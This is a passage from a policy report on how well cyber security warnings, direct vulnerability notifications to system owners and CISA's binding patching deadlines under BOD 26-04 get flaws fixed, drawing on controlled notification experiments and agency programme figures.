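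Past warnings may also have seemed wrong to the people who heard them. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Over roughly that period, the share of surveyed businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43%, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. These figures do not refute the forecast, because the survey counts only attacks that firms noticed, and most were phishing. But a shop owner who remembered the forecast could reasonably have concluded that not much had happened. In November 2026 the messages were again hard to reconcile. On the 3rd, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

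The rise in the share of businesses that recall guidance but do nothing about it is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. The share recalling any guidance rose from 38% to 58%, partly because the interviewers added two new government codes to the list they read out. People who only vaguely recognise a name are less likely to have acted on it, so counting more of them raises the share doing nothing even if nobody has grown tired of warnings.

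Repeating warnings can be defended because they are aimed at executives, who control budgets and forget quickly. In *Cyber chief*, a press release for its November review, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Security managers can quote that message to finance directors when they ask for money. Boards became somewhat more engaged in 2025. The share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security rose from 27% to 31%, reversing a long decline, and a manager at a large company said that its board had become less willing to take risks.

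But the interviewees mostly credited news of attacks on well-known companies, not official warnings. The manager at the large company spoke of a "building cadence of catastrophic stories". The effect was also uneven. The share of small businesses that had carried out a cyber risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. The law firm Alston & Bird concluded that the publicity had not yet led to sustained improvement across the economy.

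So repeated warnings may help at companies with a board that asks questions and staff who can act on the answers. The evidence is thinner for the smallest firms, where another general warning probably does little. The survey so far offers no evidence about the 2026 warnings. If it keeps to its usual schedule, interviewers are asking businesses the same questions this autumn, and the answers should give a first indication of whether this year's warnings got through.

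### What makes a warning usable

A warning is easier to act on if the agency specifies who should do what, and by when, and is honest about what it does not know. The 2026 statements varied in how well they did each of these.

The guidance recommended many actions, but many were too broad for an organisation to mark as done. For example, "reduce your attack surface" requires a programme of work, whereas "switch on automatic updates" is a single task. New Zealand's guidance suited its intended readers best, because a chief executive with no technical knowledge could read its questions aloud in a meeting. The Five Eyes agencies also wrote for leaders, but they set no dates for any action, even though their text uses the word "urgent".

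In December, the NCSC called for patching within hours. A company that takes three weeks to test an update can't meet that deadline and may give up on all of the guidance. A deadline for a first step would be easier to meet. KBY Technologies suggested listing every service reachable from the internet, naming an owner for each, and marking those that nobody can patch within a day. Most firms could do that within a week, or ask their IT provider to.

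Ireland stated its uncertainty most clearly. It wrote that it had no indication that attackers had a comparable tool "at this time", so readers knew the reassurance was based on current evidence and could change. In December the NCSC was also careful not to overstate AISI's result. Such caveats rarely make headlines, but they protect an agency's credibility if the expected attacks come late.

A warning with all four elements can be short, as in this invented example: "If you run a small firm with its own firewall, ask your IT provider today whether it still receives updates. If it does not, agree by Friday on a date to replace it. We do not know whether attackers are targeting this model." It would take a minute to read, and the provider would know what to check. But the agency would be sending it to every small firm in the country, including the thousands whose firewalls do not need replacing.

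## Telling owners directly that their systems are exposed

A vulnerability notification avoids that waste, because firms whose firewalls are up to date never receive one. But the agency has to find the exposed system, work out who owns it, and reach somebody who believes the message and has time to act, and each of these steps fails for some owners.

### From a scan to a repaired system

Finding exposed systems is the easy part of warning their owners. A scanner sends a short request to an internet address and reads the reply, which often gives the name and version of the software running there. The operator then checks that version against a list of known flaws. Shadowserver, a non-profit that supplies national agencies with scan data, scans 3.7 billion addresses a day on 148 ports each (ports are numbered entry points for different services), and about 381 million machines answer.

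A software version number doesn't prove that an attack would work, but trying the attack to find out could break the law. Even cautious researchers can scan more than they meant to. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, planned to study 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations using only public records and ordinary web requests, but in a repeat scan their software also opened connections to database and remote-access ports on about 150 addresses. They removed the probe and left out its findings.

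Matching an address to an owner is harder, because public registers usually name the company that supplies the connection or rents out the server, not its customer. In 2014 researchers looked up 212,805 machines that were vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. For about 60,000 of them (28%), the lookup returned Amazon or RIPE, which allocates internet addresses in Europe. Neither ran the machines, so the researchers dropped them before sending any messages.

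If an agency can identify only the hosting company, its notice may not reach the system's owner. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Most handled such notices routinely, but they considered the security of a customer's web application the customer's responsibility, and low fees gave them little reason to pursue it. They typically removed a phishing page but left the flaw that had let criminals put it there.

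In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues measured whether warning emails are delivered and opened. In February 2017 they emailed the contacts for more than 20,000 websites. For 13% to 15% of the sites, every email bounced. An internet standard reserves the mailbox name "security" for such reports, but 85% of the first emails to those mailboxes bounced. Spam filters probably stopped many more. Among sites with exposed code, recipients opened the email at 10% of those using Google's mail service and 37% of those using smaller providers.

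The last step is to scan again. A machine that no longer responds may have been repaired, switched off or moved to a new address, and a scan cannot always distinguish between these. Researchers therefore compare the notified owners with a control group whom they notify later. Machines disappear from both groups, so they measure the effect of the notice as the difference between the groups.

A hypothetical example shows how losses at each step add up. A scan finds 10,000 exposed systems, each with a different owner. The agency can identify 60% of the owners, 80% of its messages arrive, and half the recipients act. It therefore writes to 6,000 owners and reaches 4,800, of whom 2,400 fix their systems. Perfect delivery would raise that total to 3,000, and adding ten percentage points to all three rates would raise it to 3,780. If 13% of the 4,800 recipients would have fixed the flaw in the same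 period without a message, 624 of the 2,400 fixes would have happened anyway.

Stock and colleagues measured rates for the later steps. They sent emails about websites that had accidentally published their code repositories and websites running outdated versions of WordPress, a popular program for building sites. For each problem, the emails to one group loaded an image from the researchers' server, which showed when somebody opened the email.

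| Stage | Exposed code repositories | Outdated WordPress sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the group | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Also opened the full report | 129 | 96 |
| Also fixed the flaw | 96 | 32 |

The number of opened emails is a minimum, since some mail programs do not load images. Even by that count, most people who opened the email did not read the report. Three-quarters of the repository owners who read the report fixed the flaw, but only a third of the WordPress owners did. Stock and colleagues later wrote to 360 WordPress owners who had seen a report and done nothing. Of the 15 who replied, six thought a fix was unnecessary, some because they planned to stop using WordPress.

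At the rate the experiment found across all the notified groups, about 2,400 of 10,000 exposed repositories would be fixed in six weeks, the same number as in the invented example. But about 1,300 of those would have been fixed without a notice. Of 10,000 outdated WordPress sites, about 1,650 would be fixed with a notice and 1,420 without one, so the emails would add only about 230 fixes.

### Experiments with a control group

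The Heartbleed researchers began emailing network operators three weeks after the flaw became public. They wrote to half of the contacts first and the rest nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the half not yet contacted. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed. Many had meant to patch but had missed the machines that the researchers found, which suggests that the list of addresses was the useful part of the notice.

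Two years later, another experiment compared warnings about several problems. A detailed email to the network's registered contact roughly tripled the share of contacts who acted within two weeks when the problem was an industrial control system that anyone could reach over the internet. No message made a difference for servers that criminals were already using to flood other networks with traffic. At best, 18% of contacts acted.

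The same researchers asked national CERTs to pass on some of the findings. Two days later, 1.7% of the control-system contacts in that group had acted, compared with 6.8% of those who got the detailed email directly. Sending everything to US-CERT, then the American national team, for distribution worked no better than notifying no one.

*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a more successful attempt. In 2018, researchers wrote to 168 national CSIRTs about a weakness in the internet's address system and included a link to a page where each team could compare its progress with the others'. Over three campaigns, owners fixed 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable name servers, the machines that look up addresses. However, the researchers wrote to every national team with affected systems, so there was no uncontacted country to compare against. About 2% of the teams replied that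 the problem was outside their mandate.

The largest effect comes from an experiment on a legal problem rather than a security flaw. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, identified German websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking service, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. Data protection law required the setting, and owners could easily switch it on. The researchers collected contact details for 4,594 owners by hand. Two months after the first message, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

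Vallet and Monnier's test is the most recent and the least encouraging. They sent reports for 43 domains in March 2026 and checked in November which serious problems had disappeared.

| Problem and year of the test | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 39.5% | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Exposed code repositories, 2017 | 24% | 13% | 6 weeks |
| Outdated WordPress sites, 2017 | 16% to 18% | 14% | 6 weeks |
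| Unlawful visitor tracking, 2019 | 56.6% | 9.2% | 2 months |
| Serious problems at French maritime firms, 2026 | 52% | 54% | 8 months |

The French result is based on 44 problems at organisations that received a report and 35 at others. With so few problems, the true effect could be anywhere from about 24 points worse to 20 points better, so the study could easily have missed a gain like the 11 points for code repositories. Vallet and Monnier also did not assign the reports at random, and some organisations in the comparison group may have received one. But they sent the reports to named contacts in an industry that had reason to fear an attack, and still found no sign of a large effect.

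The experiments suggest that a single email usually raises the repair rate by between zero and about 12 percentage points. Stivala and colleagues put the usual repair rate for web flaws after a notice at 20% to 30%, but the control groups show that some of those repairs would have happened anyway.

### What gets owners to act

Maass and colleagues randomly varied the sender, the medium and the argument, so their experiment is the best guide to what helps. The argument mattered most. After about a month, and before any reminder, 30% of owners who got a message about visitors' privacy had acted, compared with 43% when the message mentioned the law and 50% when it also mentioned fines. Letters did better than emails (44% against 34%). A university law group did better than a computer science group (45% against 39%), with a private citizen in between. A letter from the law group that mentioned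 fines worked best, getting 61% of owners to act, compared with 18% for an email about privacy from the computer science group.

Notices about security flaws may not get the same results. The owners in the study had only one setting to change, and they were breaking a rule that many of them had heard about. Fixing a vulnerable firewall may cause an outage, and often no rule sets a deadline for it. The study also left out public bodies, which were exempt from the fines and include the town councils that agencies worry about. Still, the senders had no power to fine anybody, so an agency that is not a regulator, like the NCSC, could also mention the law in its notices. It would have to do so without making owners afraid to talk to it.

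The evidence is mixed on how much the sender of a notification matters. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) lists one experiment in which the sender mattered considerably and three in which it made little difference. Recipients in Stock and colleagues' study complained about an unfamiliar sender, and one "had to google you to know it was not phishing". A national agency should do better than a foreign university, provided that the recipient can check that the message is real, which can be done simply by calling the agency on a published number.

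Recipients also wanted the whole finding in the message because they distrusted links from strangers. In the 2016 experiment, detailed emails got the best results, though their lead over short ones was small enough to be due to chance. Translating the emails into the recipient's language did not help, and some German and Dutch recipients suspected fraud when a translated message came from an American university.

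One reminder seems worth sending. In Maass and colleagues' experiment, the share of owners who had acted rose from 41% to 57% in the month after the reminder, while the control group went from 7% to 9%. For exposed repositories, the lead over the control group grew from 7 to 11 points after Stock and colleagues' first reminder and did not grow after the second. In the 2016 experiment, a repeat message had no effect. Maass and colleagues also found by accident that a stern reminder may not make up for a mild first message. They sent a letter mentioning fines to every remaining owner in the law group's letter campaign. Owners whose first letter had been milder were less likely to respond than those whose first letter had mentioned fines, perhaps because they recognised the letterhead and did not read on.

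Other channels reach some people who ignore email, but they take much more work. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports another controlled experiment in which letters worked better than email, this time with real security flaws. In a separate study, Stock and colleagues tried letters, phone calls, web forms and social media on owners who had not reacted to their emails. They spent about 60 hours on 364 sites, and 19 owners read the report and fixed the flaw, which is more than three hours of work per fix.

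### What the agencies' own programmes report

Agencies can contact owners under an official name, and some have staff who can call them. Since January 2023 CISA has looked for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly exploit and warned the critical infrastructure organisations that own them. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, its regional staff call or email the owner with the make and model of the device, its address, how CISA found it and how to fix it. This is close to the recommendations from the experiments. According to a CISA update on the pilot, organisations that enrol in its free scanning service get faster and more targeted notices.

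CISA sends an organisation a pre-ransomware notice at a later stage, when intruders already seem to be inside its network but have not yet locked its files. Like incident response, these notices limit the damage from a compromise but do not prevent it.

The UK runs two services that warn owners directly. The NCSC's Early Warning covers only organisations that have signed up. The government's newer Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of flaw, tells the right people how to fix each one, and follows up until they do.

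| Programme | Notices | Reported result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA ransomware vulnerability warnings, 2023 | 1,754 | Owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 devices | None |
| CISA pre-ransomware notices, since late 2022 | More than 4,300 | An estimated $9 billion of damage avoided | None |
| UK Early Warning, 2022 | 34 million, to 7,523 members | No repair figure | None |
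| UK Vulnerability Monitoring Service, February 2026 | About 400 confirmed flaws resolved a month | Median repair time down from 50 to 8 days for domain flaws and from 53 to 32 for others | Earlier period only |

The first row, from CIO Dive, amounts to a 49% success rate, which appears better than most of the experiments' results. But it is unclear how many of the 852 devices were secured because of the warnings, since some of the 1,754 would probably have been safe by the end of the year anyway. In the experiments, control groups fixed anything from 9% of problems in two months to 54% in eight. ExecutiveGov (2024) also reported CISA's estimate that organisations using its scanning service could cut their exposure by 40% in the first year. Organisations that volunteer for scanning probably care more about security than most, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

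The $9 billion that DeGrazia reported in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* works out to about $2.1 million per notice. Any such figure depends on guesses about how many of the intrusions would have become ransomware attacks and what each would have cost. CISA sent 2,131 notices in 2024 up to November, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Membership of Early Warning almost doubled in a year, from 3,924 to 7,523 (NCSC, 2022). The service's 34 million notices that year come to at least 12 per member per day. Large networks probably received most of them, but a small firm that gets even one a day needs to know which ones are urgent. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the heads of Britain's 350 largest listed companies asking them to register, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The letter also encouraged smaller suppliers to join, and they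 have more to gain because the largest companies can usually afford their own scanning.

The Vulnerability Monitoring Service has the most impressive figures. The 84% in the title of the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%* refers only to flaws in domain records, which connect a website's name to its address. The reported time for these fell from 50 days to 8, while the median time for other flaws fell by 40%. The government says the times run from the alert to the fix, but it also describes the 50 days as a period in which a flaw could go unnoticed. An owner cannot be alerted to a flaw nobody has noticed, so it is unclear what the 50 days measure. Even so, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Public bodies answer to the government that runs the scanner, which may explain as much of the fall as the wording of the alerts does.

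Many national teams have no scanner of their own and rely on Shadowserver. In 2025 Shadowserver sent free daily reports to more than 9,000 organisations and 201 national CSIRTs covering 175 countries. Sponsors, grants and donations pay for the work. These figures do not show how many systems were repaired. A CSIRT that receives a report still has to find the owners and write to them, and national teams did this badly in the 2016 experiment.

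The same scans can find attackers. WIRED reported on 18 November that Shadowserver and the scanning company Censys had counted thousands of exposed copies of AI hacking frameworks such as Artex, according to an excerpt on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page. Some of those copies may belong to legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of criminals.

The American programmes have meanwhile lost staff. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left since President Trump took office, including David Stern, the driving force behind the ransomware notices. CISA planned to hire about 300 people. Members of Congress asked a government watchdog in August to examine the effects of the cuts. Two months earlier, Senator Mark Warner had asked whether they had weakened support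 for state and local bodies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). The phone calls depend on regional staff, so a shortage of them would slow the part of the service that is hardest to automate.

### Notices when attackers need only hours

Attackers first tried to exploit Heartbleed within 22 hours of its publication, and the researchers' emails went out three weeks later. Few flaws drew attackers that fast in 2014, but by April 2026 the average was 20 hours, according to IAPS. Most of the owners who acted in Maass and colleagues' experiment did so within seven to ten days, and even the British service's best median is eight days. Notices at that speed do little against the first attacks, but they still protect owners from attackers who arrive later, and most owners who get hacked through old flaws would have had time to act on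 a notice.

Owners can work much faster than these averages suggest. Maass and colleagues gave them a web page where they could test their own sites. Among those who used it and then fixed the problem, half had finished within about two hours of their first test, and a quarter within 3.3 minutes. The problem was easy to fix, but these times suggest that much of the delay comes before the right person starts work, which is the part an agency can shorten.

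An agency could start by checking stored results from earlier scans instead of waiting for the next one. With daily scans, a flaw published just after one might go unseen for almost 24 hours, longer than the average attacker needs. The stored results show which software version was running at each address, so the agency could list the probable targets within minutes of a flaw's publication. Some records will be out of date, so a few owners will get false alarms. That is acceptable when attackers are hours away, but if it happens every week, people will learn to ignore the agency's messages.

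The agency also needs owners' contact details before an emergency. Maass and colleagues took about 75 seconds per website to find an address by hand. At that pace, one person would need 208 hours for 10,000 sites. If owners register in advance, as they do with Early Warning, the agency doesn't have to search. Google's experience with hijacked websites in 2014 and 2015 suggests that registration also improves the response. More than 75% of sites recovered when Google could message a registered owner directly, compared with 43% when it only put a warning in its search results. Owners who register are likely to be more attentive to begin with, so registration itself probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The registered contact also has to be someone who can be reached at night and on weekends.

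An agency cannot call every owner. Stock and colleagues needed about ten hours to call 46 sites, or 13 minutes each. Calling 10,000 owners at that rate would take nearly 2,200 hours, a full working day for 270 people. An agency would have to reserve calls for hospitals, utilities and similar organizations, and send everyone else an automatic text or email. In that message, it should ask owners to do something quicker than patching, such as blocking access from the internet until they have tested the update. An owner who takes the median 32 days to install a fix would benefit more from disconnecting the system on the first evening than from anything the agency could do to speed up the patch.

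Since an agency cannot call everyone at once, it could also test whether calling works with little extra work. It could randomize the order of calls within each level of urgency, then compare the owners it called first with those it had not yet reached. Researchers who deliberately delay notices have to justify the risk to the control group, as *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) does at some length, but an agency with too few callers would not be delaying anybody on purpose. CISA and the NCSC could both have been doing this for years, and the results would be more useful than another count of notices sent.

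Some owners will not respond to any message, and in those cases agencies need someone with the power to act. Some internet providers cut off a vulnerable customer until the fix is in place. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this method, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports better results for this kind of notice than for email. A government can also order organisations it has authority over to fix the problem by a deadline.

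## Ordering fixes by a deadline

CISA gives such orders to civilian federal agencies as binding operational directives, which do not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and the intelligence agencies. CISA grants no waivers. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that the current rules build on, requires agencies to take a system off their network if they cannot fix it in time.

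### The list of exploited flaws

With BOD 22-01, CISA created the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalogue, its public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw if it has an identification number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and owners have a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA lists the flaw within 24 hours of getting the evidence, which comes mostly from security companies, researchers and other governments. If CISA doubts a press report, it leaves the flaw off the list until it gets better evidence.

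CISA meant the list to save work. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of all published flaws, and the severity scores many organisations use to rank flaws do not show which ones. Some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws with moderate scores. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had two weeks to fix each listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021.

CISA could set shorter deadlines for grave risks, and by 2026 it was doing so case by case. In May it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, software for managing employees' phones, according to SC Media's *Federal agencies ordered to patch Ivanti EPMM zero-day in 3 days*.

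On 10 June 2026 CISA merged BOD 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems into *BOD 26-04* (2026). The new directive explains that CISA expected AI to leave defenders even less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

### Four questions and a table

An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system over the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the system. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its own systems are exposed to the internet.

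The table below condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who have to apply the directive. CERT/CC is a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
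| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria gets the three-day deadline, although some summaries mention it only for flaws that meet all four. A flaw can therefore be urgent before anyone is known to have exploited it, which was not possible under the KEV catalogue alone. The three days are calendar days. The count starts when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first, according to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for IT service companies.

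The check is what CISA calls forensic triage, a search for signs that an intruder got in before the agency installed the patch. It is needed because a patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of the listing, the agency works out whether it needs a check. Within 24 hours it saves the contents of the machines' memory, which switching them off would erase, and then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for intruders and the third writing a report.

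The directive is vague about what counts as forensic triage, according to IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The research firm expects agencies mostly to search their logs for known traces of the attack. That would be much quicker than a full investigation, but it would miss an intruder who left no known traces.

### Three flaws sorted

In June, Ivanti published two flaws in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway between employees' phones and company systems. One let a stranger run commands with full control of the machine, and CISA listed it on Thursday 11 June with a deadline of Sunday 14 June. The other let a stranger create administrator accounts, but CISA had not listed it when ENKVA wrote about both six days later. A third flaw, in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls the links between an organisation's sites, let an attacker who had already logged in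 create or overwrite any file.

| Flaw | Reachable from the internet | In KEV | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry: running commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and a check |
| Sentry: creating administrator accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| SD-WAN Manager: overwriting files | Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |

The answers on automation and control are inferences from the flaws' descriptions, but they fit the deadlines CISA set for the two listed flaws.

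If an agency took Sentry's management interface off the internet, it would have 60 days instead of three to fix the unlisted flaw. The deadline for the listed flaw would not change, because that flaw would still meet the other three criteria.

CISA probably gave agencies two weeks to fix the Cisco flaw because it gives an attacker little control and requires a login. In the same week, CISA listed a flaw in a LiteSpeed plugin for web hosting servers and gave agencies three days to fix it. An attacker also needed existing access to use that flaw, but it gave control of the whole server.

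### How much work can wait

Before issuing the directive, CISA applied the new rules to the flaws at one large agency. Only 1% fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That leaves 39% due within 14 or 60 days.

Suppose this agency can fix 100 flaws a day. Working through all 10,000 in no particular order would take 100 days, and an urgent flaw would wait about 50 days on average. With the new rules, the agency could work at the same pace and fix every urgent flaw on the first day and, by day 40, every other flaw that has a deadline.

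Much of this saving depends on whether attacks can be automated. A flaw can wait for the next upgrade only if it is unlisted, unreachable from the internet and hard to exploit automatically. An attack counts as automatable if an attacker can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and using it. AI models are getting better at each of these steps. If they make it easy to automate attacks on the 6,000 flaws that could otherwise wait, all of those flaws would be due within 60 days, and the agency would have to fix about 167 flaws a day to clear all 10,000 in time.

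FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require providers to treat every flaw as automatable unless they have evidence that it is not (FedRAMP, 2026). If CISA made the same assumption, no fix could wait for an upgrade.

The 1% may also be a low estimate. It comes from a single agency, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. CISA gave three days for at least three of the five flaws it listed between 11 and 16 June. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that on Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Attackers could use the flaws to take over a government web server without a password. Flaws with three-day deadlines can be rare among all the flaws an agency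 has but common among those CISA announces, and staff have to drop other work for each announcement.

### Whether deadlines speed repair

To find out whether the orders work, researchers would have to compare how fast federal agencies and other organisations fixed the same listed flaws. CISA should have the federal data, because agencies report their progress to it, mostly through a central dashboard. BOD 22-01 also requires CISA to send an annual status report to the White House budget office and the national cyber director, among others.

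The best-known figures for organisations in general come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which two CISA officials quoted when they announced the directive. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the two weeks that federal agencies had. The catalogue is public, so any of these organisations could have used it to decide what to fix first.

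If the number of listed flaws that organisations had to deal with grew by 46%, they fixed as many as before, even though the share they fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations did fix, because three-quarters were still open. The typical KEV flaw therefore stays open much longer than 43 days.

Verizon's figures show how slowly organisations in general repair listed flaws, but not whether federal agencies do better. The German experiment on visitor tracking provides indirect evidence that a legal duty helps. Owners acted more often when the message mentioned the law, and more often still when it mentioned fines. Under CISA's BOD 22-01, agencies had to report on their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

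It is too early to judge BOD 26-04. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, and CISA does not appear to have published any compliance figures before then. The first useful figures would cover early 2027. They would be more informative if CISA also published how long repairs took, because an agency that fixes a flaw a day late and one that never fixes it have both missed the deadline.

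### Can a hundred agencies do it in three days?

Beardsley said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could currently meet a three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and IANS considers them shorter than those of most mature companies. Weekends make them harder to meet. The deadline for fixing Ivanti Sentry, for example, fell on a Sunday in June.

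Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, answered that deferring the less risky flaws would free up time for the urgent ones. He told reporters that CISA had discussed the deadlines with several agencies in advance and could help with the checks, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. He also thought 180 days gave agencies "a good runway". But CISA has lost almost a third of its staff, so it may not be able to help many agencies at once. Deferring routine work also doesn't give agencies the on-call staff they need at weekends.

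For most urgent flaws, at least one agency will probably miss the deadline. If each of 100 agencies independently had a 99% chance of meeting it, all of them would do so only 37% of the time. The deadline can still be worth having because faster fixes shorten the time that systems are exposed. At the 2026 average, attackers have an exploit 20 hours after a flaw is published. An owner who takes 14 days from publication to fix the flaw is therefore exposed for 316 hours, compared with 100 hours for one who takes five days and 52 for one who takes three.

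### When the patch does harm

A patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and a three-day deadline leaves little time to test it. In October the FBI removed a contractor who had failed to install a patch on the bureau's jobs site, from which hackers had stolen personal details of thousands of employees. In *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, Woollacott (2026) reports that David Neeson of the security company Barrier Networks suggested there might have been a good reason for the delay, such as a possible effect on another critical system, though nobody has confirmed this.

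Under BOD 22-01, CISA removes a flaw from the catalogue if the patch does more harm than the flaw would, and restores it once the software maker has corrected the patch. This protects agencies that have not yet installed the patch, but only after others have found the fault. An agency with a special difficulty can ask CISA for help, and the agency can isolate a system until it has tested the patch. Isolating an internal test server is easy enough, but isolating a site where people apply for jobs or benefits would cause the outage that the agency was trying to avoid.

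### Flaws exploited before they are listed

CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has been attacked. The hacking group ShinyHunters exploited a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft, a widely used personnel records system, from 27 May to 9 June, according to Rapid7's *Active Exploitation of Oracle PeopleSoft Zero-Day CVE-2026-35273*. Oracle published a fix on 10 June, and CISA listed the flaw two days later, 16 days after the first known attack. By then the group claimed to have broken into more than 100 organisations, according to *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation Impacting Oracle PeopleSoft Enterprise PeopleTools* by Cal-CSIC, California's state cyber centre.

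According to figures that CISA published with BOD 22-01, attackers had used 42% of the exploited flaws by the day they were disclosed, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. A deadline counted from disclosure could not have prevented the earliest of those attacks. The law firm Wiley Rein objected that CISA's guidance did not deal with flaws exploited before they were listed or flaws that had no patch.

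The objection is only partly right. For most flaws that give an attacker total control, an agency must check for compromise after CISA lists the flaw, and this check is meant to find intruders who got in before the patch. The three-day limit also covers some flaws that CISA has not listed. If Oracle had known of the PeopleSoft flaw and published a fix before anyone attacked, an agency with an exposed system would have had three days from finding the flaw to install the fix, because an attacker could use the flaw to take control over the internet without logging in. Until a patch exists, an agency can only disconnect the system or block the attack some other way, so a patching deadline doesn't help.

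### Orders that pass through contractors

In the FBI case, an outside organisation managed the platform that the hackers broke into. Two people told Reuters that the platform was PeopleSoft and the organisation was the consultancy Accenture (Winter and Satter, 2026, *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*). It is not known whether the hackers used the flaw that CISA had listed in June. If they did, the patch had been available for about three months.

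BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors unless their contracts require it, so agencies have to review those contracts and change them where necessary. Until they do, an agency can be responsible for a deadline that only its contractor can meet.

Cloud providers face a stronger penalty than agencies. From 7 December FedRAMP requires them to follow new rules that match CISA's deadlines. Providers that need longer can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will withdraw the certification of any that still do not comply, which ends their approval for federal work. Until now most had followed a process based on monthly scans, in which a flaw could go unnoticed for 30 days, ten times the three-day limit. FedRAMP lets providers delay a full repair if they first reduce the risk enough, for example by cutting off access from the internet.

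### Beyond the federal government

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told CyberScoop that BOD 26-04 joined similar guidance from India and the UK. In December Britain's NCSC asked for patches on internet-connected systems "within hours", whereas CISA allows three days for its most urgent group. But the NCSC was only giving advice, while CISA's deadlines are mandatory for about a hundred agencies. Wiley Rein worries that people will mistake those deadlines for a standard that every company should meet. A private company has to meet a patching deadline only if a law, a regulator or a contract sets one.

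## Regulation, certification and the gap between compliance and security

Few cyber security laws set such a deadline. Most require organisations to take "appropriate" measures and leave them to work out what that means, and a regulator can correct them if they get it wrong. A law written this way can cover both a power station and a parcel company. But each organisation has to turn a general duty into specific actions and prove that it has taken them, and some of the protection can be lost in the process.

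### From a duty to an audit

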